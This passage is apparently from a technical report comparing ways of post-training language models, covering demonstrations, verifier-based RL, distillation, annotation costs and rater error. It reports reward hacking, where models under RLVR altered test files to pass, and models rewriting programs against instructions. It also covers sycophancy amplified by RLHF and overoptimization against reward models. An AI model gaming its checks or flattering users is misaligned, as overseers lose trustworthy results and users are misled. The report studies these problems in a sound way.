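The figure for R1-Zero is also too high in one respect. When a problem has a stored answer, any number of checks against it contain no more information about the task than the answer does, because anyone who knows the answer can work out every result. A thousand checks on the pencil problem therefore contain no more information than the number 6. But a model that practices against that answer may learn a method, which it is unlikely to get from seeing the answer alone. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that leaving the reasoning out of demonstrations removed almost all of the benefit. Bits have a serious weakness as a way to predict how well a model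 will learn, because they measure what a learner with unlimited computing power could deduce and leave out the work of turning an answer into a method.

### Whether a few relevant bits are enough

Defenders of reinforcement learning argue that the few bits from a check matter more because they concern exactly the goal. A demonstration mixes the steps that lead to the right answer with incidental wording, and the SFT loss treats both alike. Defenders also point out that reinforcement learning can improve a model within a few dozen steps, and that SFT on the model's own successful attempts works less well even though it computes a loss on every token.

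The best evidence on relevance comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning provides few but relevant bits, a very small change to the model should be enough to store them. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes and control small changes throughout the network. They compared GRPO with SFT on the school word problems in GSM8K.

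| Numbers trained | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The relevance argument predicts this, since SFT would have to store the wording along with the method. But the SFT model was trained on solutions it had not written, and Morris and colleagues note that training on its own outputs might give different results.

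The size of the gains is also uncertain. The paper's text gives the untrained model's accuracy as 76%, but a results table, which takes its baseline from earlier work, gives 88.2%. Against the higher figure, training 13 numbers added only about 3 points. The experiment doesn't show that 26 bytes are enough to teach arithmetic. Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

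Reinforcement learning does improve a model quickly in some cases. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, it brought a base model to its final level on the AIME in 70 steps. But each step can include hundreds of attempts, as R1-Zero's did. The comparison with pretraining is also unfair, because reinforcement learning starts with a network that has already learned a great deal, while pretraining starts with a random one.

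Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a case where training with automatic checks improved a model slowly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in simulated AI training jobs, and a program graded its answers with partial credit. On the harder test tasks, 1,200 demonstrations raised the average score from 0.309 to 0.828, while sixty steps of GRPO, with 128 attempts in each, raised it only to 0.325. The demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that generated the tasks. The study used one small model and one random seed, and its learning rate was low, so a longer run might have done better.

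Sagtani and Garg also ran GRPO after SFT, and it brought no detectable gain on the same tasks. They hypothesize that this is because the model often repeated the same mistake. On 95 of the 160 tasks it had not mastered, three separate attempts earned identical scores. GRPO learns from score differences between attempts, so it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, even if a demonstration could.

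The evidence for training a model on its own successes is weaker than defenders of the method suggest. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared PPO with RAFT, which keeps a model's correct attempts and trains on them as demonstrations. PPO averaged 52.5% accuracy and RAFT 52.3%. An improved version of RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Hou and colleagues found that SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning when it had as many correct solutions.

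The model wrote the attempts itself, so the only new information about the task is which attempts passed the check. SFT on those attempts therefore has no advantage in bits, and even a large gap would not refute the bit count. Random differences between samples can still change the model. In another Thinking Machines Lab experiment, Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions after SFT on its own unfiltered responses.

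The evidence supports the claim that a small, well-aimed update can greatly improve a model that is already capable. The broader explanation, that demonstrations fail because irrelevant bits drown out the relevant ones, is still a conjecture, and so is Ord's suggestion that too few bits will make future models narrower.

Both sides accept that a model must sometimes succeed for checks to teach it much. Ord points out that each check gives almost no information when the success rate is near zero, and Schulman's limit falls to zero if no attempt earns a reward. The defenders agree that pretraining or demonstrations must first get the model to succeed some of the time. Tasks on which every attempt fails are central to the later question of whether checks can add new abilities.

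### A grade for every token

On-policy distillation tries to combine the detail of a demonstration with practice on the model's own attempts. As Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes it, the student writes an attempt and a stronger teacher model grades each token. The teacher doesn't write a solution. It only computes how probable it would have found each of the student's tokens, and the reward for token $y_t$ is

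$$r_t = \log \frac{p_T(y_t)}{p_S(y_t)}$$

where $p_T(y_t)$ and $p_S(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give that token after the prompt and everything the student has written so far. Averaged over the student's attempts, the negative of this reward is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between student and teacher, so training pulls the student toward the teacher.

Suppose the student writes that 7 boxes of 12 make 94 pencils, subtracts 78 and answers 16. A checker rejects the answer, and GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same negative advantage, including the correct subtraction. A teacher scores each token separately. If the student gave "94" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.001, that token receives a reward of −5.3. The answer "16" receives almost no penalty, because it follows from the earlier mistake and the teacher gives it about the same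 probability as the student does. The lab observed this in a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the teacher penalized the phrases that led the student to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer.

The lab began with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60% on the 2024 AIME after SFT on solutions to 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, using 9 times as much compute as distillation if the solutions already existed and 30 times as much if a teacher model had to generate them. It did not run the longer SFT, so these ratios are extrapolated from a trend. The article also quotes results from Qwen's developers, who started both methods from the same model.

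| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The lab trained one copy of a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy, which caught up in under 10 steps. The lab reports that this teaching took 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning. But the teacher existed only because of the reinforcement learning run, so the reduction applies to passing on a skill, not to discovering it. The lab accepts this and says reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for good strategies.

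In standard on-policy distillation, the student also has nothing more to learn once it matches the teacher, because every reward is then zero. The method therefore has the same cap as training on demonstrations. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) cites a variant that weights rewards differently and can let a student surpass its teacher.

### When the teacher's grades mislead

A teacher model that scores higher doesn't always teach better. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size that had gone through further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to that teacher. The same student didn't improve when trained with a slightly stronger 7-billion-parameter teacher. When the team used the smaller teacher as the student instead, training with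 the larger one undid its gains from reinforcement learning, even though the larger model scored slightly higher. They conclude that a teacher must reason in a way close enough to the student's and have learned something the student hasn't.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the strongest teacher it tested was the least effective. That teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. In one of Li's experiments, with the same student, a similar model was the better of two teachers. The teams may have trained their teachers differently. They also disagree about what makes a teacher effective. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* attributes success to the teacher giving higher probability to tokens in correct attempts than to tokens in incorrect ones. But in Li's main comparison, the teacher that failed separated correct from incorrect attempts about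 as well as the one that succeeded.

Long attempts also cause problems for on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues cut off the student's attempts at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuation was more accurate than the student's by 37 percentage points, but after 16,000 the gap was only 2 points. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) suggests that once a student has gone wrong, the teacher divides its probability between continuing the mistaken reasoning and turning back, so its grades can reward more of the same mistake. In Li's experiments, training worked best with attempts of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. On-policy distillation may therefore be least reliable on the long tasks where a single check provides the least information per token.

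Giving the teacher the answer can make the student less accurate. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, used each model as its own teacher, adding information such as a worked solution to the teacher's prompt. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell by as much as 17% in relative terms. In related tests with a larger teacher, the teacher penalized words that signal reconsideration when it had the solution, but supported them when it didn't. The students of the informed teacher then checked their work less often and backtracked less.

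### What would settle the dispute

A fair test would train several copies of one model on the same problems with the same total compute, including the compute used to produce demonstrations or a teacher. One copy would learn from demonstrations, another from its own successful attempts, another from checks through GRPO and another from a teacher's grades. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) makes part of this comparison, between GRPO and SFT on filtered attempts, using a preregistered plan.

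The test would also need to vary conditions for which the two theories predict different results. If learning depends on the number of bits, improvement per attempt should be greatest near a 50% pass rate, and longer attempts should reduce improvement per unit of compute even when the problems are no harder. If it depends on relevance, demonstrations in many writing styles should slow SFT, while similar variety in the model's own attempts should do little harm to GRPO. Sagtani and Garg's hypothesis also predicts that GRPO should gain more when the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. The problems would have to be of a kind absent from pretraining, because otherwise a large gain from a few bits may only mean that the model had already learned to solve them.

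## How to divide a fixed annotation budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to weigh how much each kind of feedback improves the model against what it costs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this choice for demonstrations and rankings in *Balancing the Budget*. They fixed the total number of examples and varied the share that were demonstrations.

They trained models on four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school word problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget, and rankings made up the rest. They trained each model with SFT on the demonstrations and then with DPO on the rankings. They repeated this with several sizes of Llama and Qwen models, for more than 1,000 training runs in total.

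Demonstrations alone gave the best results below about 1,000 examples, and the best mix shifted toward rankings as the number grew. On summarization, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations, so a poor split could waste three quarters of the budget. The pattern was similar for KTO, another method of training on preferences.

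The result is weakest for mathematics, where even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone. Accuracy may have been rising so slowly by 5,000 examples that 15,000 more would have added little under any split. For summarization and helpfulness, GPT-4o judged outputs by comparing them with reference responses, which resembles the comparisons DPO trains on.

All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the rankings came from fixed datasets. The team did not train a reward model or collect new comparisons as the models improved. The experience of Meta's developers and experiments by Swamy's team suggest that each of these steps can make rankings more useful. The team also did not train any model on automatic checks.

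### Why rankings alone failed at mathematics

When DPO was applied directly to base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually got better at summarization and instruction following, but improved only modestly at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations, before applying DPO, raised scores on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

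One of their test questions asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs \$5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs \$33 and the other twice as much, so the answer is \$104. The table shows how four versions of Llama 3.1 8B responded and the average length of each version's responses to 50 such questions.

| Training after the base model | Response to the boots question | Average length in characters |
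|---|---|---|
| None | \$200, with no working | 289 |
| 10,000 rankings | Numbered steps that repeat "38 + 0" and reach no answer | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the \$5 and answers \$94 | 426 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 rankings | Clear steps and the right answer | 446 |

Rankings alone made the model write text that looked like reasoning, but it did not learn the required format or become much more accurate. After a thousand demonstrations taught it the format, the rankings could improve what it wrote in each step.

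Raghavendra and colleagues' explanation is that DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. A base model that usually answers in a few words has to change a lot to write out a solution, whereas a model trained on some demonstrations already writes in roughly the right way. Weakening the penalty helped slightly, which fits this explanation but suggests that the penalty is only part of the problem.

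The rankings may be another part. The solutions in the mathematics pairs came from a model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations. The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred solution gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if the model remains unlikely to write either. If both solutions to the pencil problem go step by step, comparing them can show which steps are better, but does little to train the model to start writing steps.

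R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics without demonstrations, but it was a far larger model and was rewarded whenever one of its own attempts was correct. The cold-start failure therefore applies to training smaller models on fixed rankings, and is not evidence that every method needs demonstrations first.

### What labels and environments cost

Raghavendra and colleagues took their prices for human labels from earlier research, which put them at \$0.50 to \$1.00 per demonstration and \$0.67 per ranking. They had GPT-4o label school mathematics problems for far less, at \$0.0023 per demonstration and \$0.0011 per ranking. Training on 10,000 of these examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for \$1.75 an hour, so labels accounted for most of the cost even when a model produced them.

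The team also recalculated its results for mathematics and instruction following at other prices, with a demonstration costing from one fifth to ten times the price of a ranking. At most of these prices, it was best to buy some demonstrations and then spend most of the money on rankings. Spending a larger share on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than rankings.

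Labels that require professional knowledge cost much more. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, pays them \$111 an hour on average, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. The experts write cases and questions hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. By Mercor's own compilation of salary data, the average AI trainer earns \$31 an hour. At that rate, \$1.00 pays for less than two minutes of work, so the prices in *Balancing the Budget* only make sense for quick tasks.

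Advertised pay also varies by platform. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* recorded rates from \$24 to \$300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance.

Developers pay more than contractors receive. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than \$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That comes to about \$1.5 billion a year. Dagens PS puts the company's annualized gross revenue at over \$2 billion in June. If the two figures cover similar periods, customers pay roughly \$1.40 for every dollar that reaches a contractor.

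Automatic checks for office work and software engineering need more than an answer key. Developers buy reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings such as a copy of a website or a code repository), along with tasks and a program or language model to grade the work. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute. Several interviewees put the price of a task at \$200 to \$2,000. Two founders said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

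SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites for about \$20,000 each and can reuse them for later models.

| Purchase | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration, quick task | \$0.50–1.00 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Human ranking, quick task | \$0.67 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| An hour of a lawyer's work | \$60–150 | Dagens PS |
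| An hour of a doctor's work | \$110–250 | Dagens PS |
| One task for an environment | \$200–2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About \$20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a product like Slack | About \$300,000 | Barber and Denain |

Training on environments also takes a lot of computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* values computing at \$15 per million tokens, the price of using Grok 4 at the time. At that price, a 100,000-token attempt costs \$1.50, and training uses many attempts per task. The article predicted that the total would rise about fivefold within a year, to a few thousand dollars per task, and argued that economizing on the tasks themselves would then be wasteful. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if customers accept this argument. Barber and Denain quote the company's figure as \$2,400 per task.

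A laboratory can also use an environment to produce demonstrations, by keeping the successful attempts for SFT. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer this, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

### Comparing demonstrations with checks

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare SFT and training with automatic checks, which *Balancing the Budget* does not. They hold different things equal, and none compares the two methods at equal cost to the developer.

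In *Is it RL or Data?*, Lakshya Chaudhry asked how best to use a fixed set of problems with known answers. Each problem asks for a result, such as a count or a median, after filtering and transforming a range of whole numbers. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 of these problems, either with GRPO or with SFT on the model's own correct attempts. In the two comparisons with equal sampling, each method could use 19,200 attempts. Chaudhry tried nine settings for SFT on each set of problems but only one for GRPO, so any advantage from tuning went to SFT.

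GRPO scored 8.4 points higher than SFT after training on easy problems and 9.2 points higher after training on problems of mixed difficulty. SFT barely improved on the base model's 67.3%. One reason may be that successful attempts come mostly from problems the model can already solve. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but accounted for only 595 of its 7,961 correct attempts.

RAFT also trains on correct attempts, yet it nearly matched PPO in the earlier comparison. The results may differ because RAFT collects new attempts as the model improves, whereas Chaudhry drew all the SFT attempts from the base model. In a third comparison, on a selected subset of the mixed problems, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Collecting the SFT attempts in three rounds recovered 3.2 of those points, so fresh attempts close some of the gap, and collecting them more often might close more.

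*No Labels, No Problem* (2025) made a similar comparison for questions about images. Its SFT data were attempts from the reinforcement learning run that scored at least 0.7 with the same checker. The table combines these results with those of Sagtani and Garg, whose fault-diagnosis experiment was covered in the discussion of information per label. The scores for that study are from 241 tasks that varied the wording and details of the training tasks.

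| Test | SFT data | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number problems, trained on easy set | Model's own correct attempts | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| Number problems, trained on mixed set | Model's own correct attempts | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| Omni3D-Bench, spatial reasoning | High-scoring attempts | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| RoboSpatial, spatial reasoning | High-scoring attempts | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| CountBenchQA, counting objects | High-scoring attempts | 74.5 | 75.9 |
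| Fault diagnosis | Perfect answers from the task generator | 85.5 | 37.0 |

Reinforcement learning did better than SFT whenever the SFT data were attempts that had passed or scored well on the check, but far worse when the data were perfect demonstrations. A developer who can buy only answer keys should therefore expect more from reinforcement learning, while one who can afford excellent demonstrations has reason to try those first.

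Sagtani and Garg recommend that order. They also advise measuring any later reinforcement learning against the SFT model, since a comparison with the starting model would attribute gains from the demonstrations to the checks. In their study, GRPO after SFT added 0.33 points on the tasks in the last row, compared with 51.5 from the demonstrations. But their demonstrations cost almost nothing, so the choice would be very different for a developer paying doctors for perfect diagnoses.

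In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to divide training between SFT and reinforcement learning. They gave small models eight passes through the training data and varied how many used each method. One task was to predict how a genetic variant leads to disease. They tested the models on molecular networks the models had trained on and on unfamiliar ones.

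Models trained with a little SFT followed by more reinforcement learning did best on unfamiliar cases, and one to three passes of SFT generally worked best. On the genetic task, the best mixed schedules reached about 78% accuracy on unfamiliar networks, while SFT alone reached 71% with one model and 68% with another. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than a mixture. More SFT helped on familiar networks, so the best division depends partly on whether the developer wants the model to handle new kinds of cases.

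A pass of reinforcement learning takes more compute than a pass of SFT because the model has to write several attempts at each problem. Fesser and colleagues therefore present their result as a split of passes, and say that finding the exact best split would require comparing splits at equal compute. Their result is still consistent with the finding in *Balancing the Budget* that a small share of demonstrations is a useful start.

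In a separate experiment on predicting protein function with a single pass of SFT, adding demonstrations brought little further benefit after about 8,000 to 12,000 of the 20,000 available. A developer could plot performance against the number of demonstrations to decide when to stop buying more.

### Training on demonstrations and checks together

Most recipes use demonstrations first and checks later, and nothing in the later stage requires the model to keep the style it learned from people. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two in a method called VARL. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell human work from the model's output. The language model then earns a reward for correct work that the discriminator takes for a person's:

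$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\,D(x,\phi(y))$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the checker accepts response $y$ to task $x$ and 0 otherwise. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the response, and $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input features, such as the final code without the reasoning. A bug fix that passes its tests scores 0.8 if the discriminator estimates an 80% chance that a human wrote it, and 0.1 if it estimates a 10% chance. A fix that fails the tests scores 0 regardless of the discriminator's estimate.

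Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on fixing faulty Python programs. It raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as RLVR did. Models trained with RLVR often rewrote whole programs, against the instructions in the prompt, while models trained with VARL made changes about as small as those in human fixes. Training with SFT or the discriminator alone also led to small changes, but neither improved accuracy much.

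For short stories, the team replaced the checker with a language model that compared each story with one written by a human. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. RLVR had a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

In a third test, the model had to combine numbers to reach a target and return its solution along with the test file. Training ran the returned file, so the model could cheat by altering the tests to earn the reward. After SFT followed by RLVR, more than 96% of responses cheated, with or without a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. With VARL, 1% did, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

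Damani and colleagues think the discriminator discouraged cheating because, once cheating became common, an altered test file was a sign that the model being trained had written the response. The discriminator discouraged cheating even though 10% of the demonstrations also contained it. In this test, the demonstrations came from another model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Damani and colleagues do not claim that VARL will always prevent reward hacking.

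VARL does not remove the need to pay for both kinds of feedback. The three experiments used 22,000, 25,000 and 15,000 training examples. At \$1.00 per demonstration, these would cost \$15,000 to \$25,000, although the human demonstrations came from existing datasets. The experiments did not test how few demonstrations would be enough. Training two models against each other can also be unstable, and the choice of features matters. When the discriminator saw whole stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training.

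### What \$10,000 buys

Suppose a developer has \$10,000 and can buy demonstrations at \$1.00 and rankings at \$0.67. Spending 10% of the budget on demonstrations buys 1,000 of them, and the remaining \$9,000 buys about 13,400 rankings. Demonstrations are then about 7% of the examples, close to the share that fixed the cold-start problem. Making them a quarter of the examples would take a third of the budget.

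The developer could also buy problems with answer keys, which it pays for once and can use for any number of attempts. If $B$ is the budget, $F$ the price of a problem with a confirmed answer, $c$ the computing cost of an attempt and $k$ the number of attempts per problem, the number of problems is

$$N = \frac{B}{F + kc}$$

The table assumes that $F$ is \$20, $c$ is 5 cents and $k$ is 100, so each problem costs \$25 in total. These three figures are invented for illustration.

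| Plan | Demonstrations | Rankings | Problems | Checked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of money on demonstrations, rest on rankings | 1,000 | 13,400 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of examples are demonstrations, rest rankings | 3,300 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of money on demonstrations, rest on answer keys | 1,000 | 0 | 360 | 36,000 |
| Answer keys only | 0 | 0 | 400 | 40,000 |

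For summaries like the one of the bridge article, only the first three plans are available. For mathematics, 360 problems might be enough to improve a narrow skill. Chaudhry raised accuracy from 67.3% to 78.8% with 100 problems and 192 attempts at each, which would cost \$2,960 at the assumed prices. But Tülu 3, a general assistant, used about 30,000 prompts for its RLVR stage, which would cost about \$600,000 at \$20 each. Its developers could use existing datasets and programs that test constraints. If the developer in this example could also find existing problems and pay only \$1.00 to confirm each answer, \$9,000 would cover 1,500 problems with 100 attempts at each.

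A new problem that challenges a strong model may cost more than \$20. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a personal essay by circe, describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a data-labeling platform. The advertised rate was \$50 an hour, but half the assigned tasks were reviews that paid \$25 an hour. Writers earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly, so they bore some of the cost of finding hard ones.

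Environment tasks are even more expensive. They cost \$200 to \$2,000 each, so \$10,000 buys between 5 and 50 of them before computing costs. If each task also needed \$2,400 of computing, the same budget would cover only two or three.

Answer keys become better value if the developer reuses them to train another model. Running the same 36,000 attempts again would cost \$1,800 at the assumed 5 cents each and require no new labels. However, a problem stops being useful once the model nearly always solves it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task when the pass rate reaches about 70%, so a stronger successor may need harder problems even though the old answers are still correct.

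The price of expertise could also change whether a developer should buy demonstrations or rankings. Suppose an expert earns Mercor's average of \$111 an hour and needs 30 minutes to write a demonstration or 10 minutes to rank two responses. Each demonstration then costs \$55.50 and each ranking \$18.50. Spending 10% of the \$10,000 on demonstrations and the rest on rankings would buy 18 demonstrations and 486 rankings, while spending all of it on demonstrations would buy 180. Either way the developer has fewer than 1,000 examples, the range in which Raghavendra and colleagues found demonstrations alone most effective. They did not test professional work, but their results suggest that the same \$10,000 should go mostly to rankings when labels are cheap and to demonstrations when labels require an expert.

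## What happens when human judges are wrong

Training on rankings relies on people recognizing better work than they can produce, but they can misjudge it in several ways. A tired rater may pick the worse of two summaries of the bridge article by accident. A group of raters may prefer the summary that sounds more confident, regardless of its content. Raters without time to read the article cannot tell that a summary gives the wrong reopening date. Buying more labels corrects the accidents, but it does little about a bias that raters share or a mistake that none of them can see.

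### What 73% agreement implies

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers is fairly typical. Ouyang and colleagues report that a second group of labelers on that project, who supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. They add that the researchers on the earlier Reddit summarization project agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so familiarity with a task does not remove disagreement. In *HREF* (2024), agreement among screened annotators ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the kind of task. Annotators in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) agreed 72% of the time when comparing two responses, but 84% when judging only whether one response was acceptable.

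Agreement can be converted into accuracy under simple assumptions. Suppose that one response is truly better, that every rater picks it with the same probability $a$, and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2a^2 - 2a + 0.27 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.46}}{2} \approx 0.839$$

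Each rater is right about 84% of the time. Raters who were right only about 16% of the time would agree with each other just as often, so agreement alone cannot rule out that possibility.

If either response was equally likely to be the better one, a perfect comparison would provide 1 bit. A rater with 84% accuracy provides $1 - H(0.839)$, where $H$ is the binary entropy used earlier for checks:

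$$1 + 0.839\log_2 0.839 + 0.161\log_2 0.161 \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of each | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 77% | 87% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 |

At 73% agreement, the 1.4 million pairs that Meta collected for *Llama 2* would contain at most about 0.5 million bits.

The InstructGPT reward model matched its labelers' choices 72% of the time, and the labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a flawless judge would match the labelers' choices only 84% of the time, because the labelers are wrong in the other 16%. A reward model that matches 72% of their choices is right about 82% of the time, nearly as often as one labeler. The similarity between 72% and 73% therefore doesn't mean that the reward model had learned everything it could from the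 labels.

These figures are averages, and real pairs vary in difficulty. Raters may nearly always agree that a summary full of errors is the worse one, but split evenly between two good ones. When the choice is a matter of taste, neither response is better, so the 84% has no meaning.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

If three independent raters with 84% accuracy vote on a pair, the majority is right 93% of the time, and with five raters it is right 97% of the time. But the majority verdict of three raters provides about 0.64 bits of information, while the same raters labeling three different pairs provide about 1.1 bits in total. A reward model can average out random errors across many pairs, so a developer usually does better to buy labels for new pairs than repeated votes on the same pair.

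Suppose raters choose the worse of two summaries 60% of the time when it is more confidently worded. The majority of 101 raters would then be wrong about 98% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference rate means the worse summary scores 0.41 points higher, and more labels only make the estimate of that lead more precise. Random errors shrink the difference between two scores but leave the better response ahead, whereas a strong enough bias reverses the order.

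Shared bias can make labels look more reliable than they are. Raters who always choose the longer of two summaries will always agree with each other, even if length is unrelated to quality and they are right only half the time. High agreement is therefore evidence that raters are consistent, but developers need some outside standard to learn whether they are right.

Real preference data contains a bias toward sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing human comparisons, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. RLHF can make this bias much stronger in the model than it was in the raters. Suppose raters choose the response that agrees with a mistaken user 55% of the time when the two responses are otherwise equal, which gives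 agreement a reward lead of 0.2 points. Under the RLHF objective, that lead multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time before RLHF would do so 76% of the time afterward.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this effect formally. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, it finds that whether agreement with the user becomes more or less common depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward, measured on the starting model's responses. Roughly, agreement becomes more common if the responses that agree score higher on average than those that don't. Raters' liking for agreement therefore need not make it more common, if the responses that agree are bad enough in other ways to score lower. The paper calls the earlier evidence of amplification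 mostly observational, because it often could not separate the effect of a biased reward from that of the training algorithm.

### When a higher score means a worse response

A reward model picks up its raters' faults and adds some of its own, because it can only estimate what they would choose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much a language model can be trained against a reward model before true quality starts to fall. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized language models against these smaller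 models and tracked the gold score.

The team used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the small reward model's score generally kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score:

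$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the position of its peak:

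$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The gold score at the peak is $\alpha^2/4\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The table uses invented constants to show the shapes. Both methods have $\alpha = 1$, and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-$n$ and 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| $d$ | Responses per prompt for best-of-$n$ | Gold score, best-of-$n$ | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
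|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 | 1.23 |
| 8 | Impractical | Impractical | −0.32 |

In these examples, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$ and reinforcement learning at about 2.7. The real runs had a similar pattern, in which reinforcement learning needed more drift than best-of-$n$ both to improve the model and to damage it, and its peak was higher. The team chose the formula for best-of-$n$ from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then successfully used it to predict results with up to 60,000.

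One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the small model scored much higher than "A sponge" and the gold judge scored much lower. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold judge scored it above "A sponge". Few people would, so even the gold judge is an imperfect substitute for a person.

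Gao and colleagues separate two reasons why the scores diverge. The reward model may equal the true score plus random noise. If both are normally distributed, with variances $V$ and $N$, then on average a response that scores one point higher is truly better by

$$\frac{V}{V+N}$$

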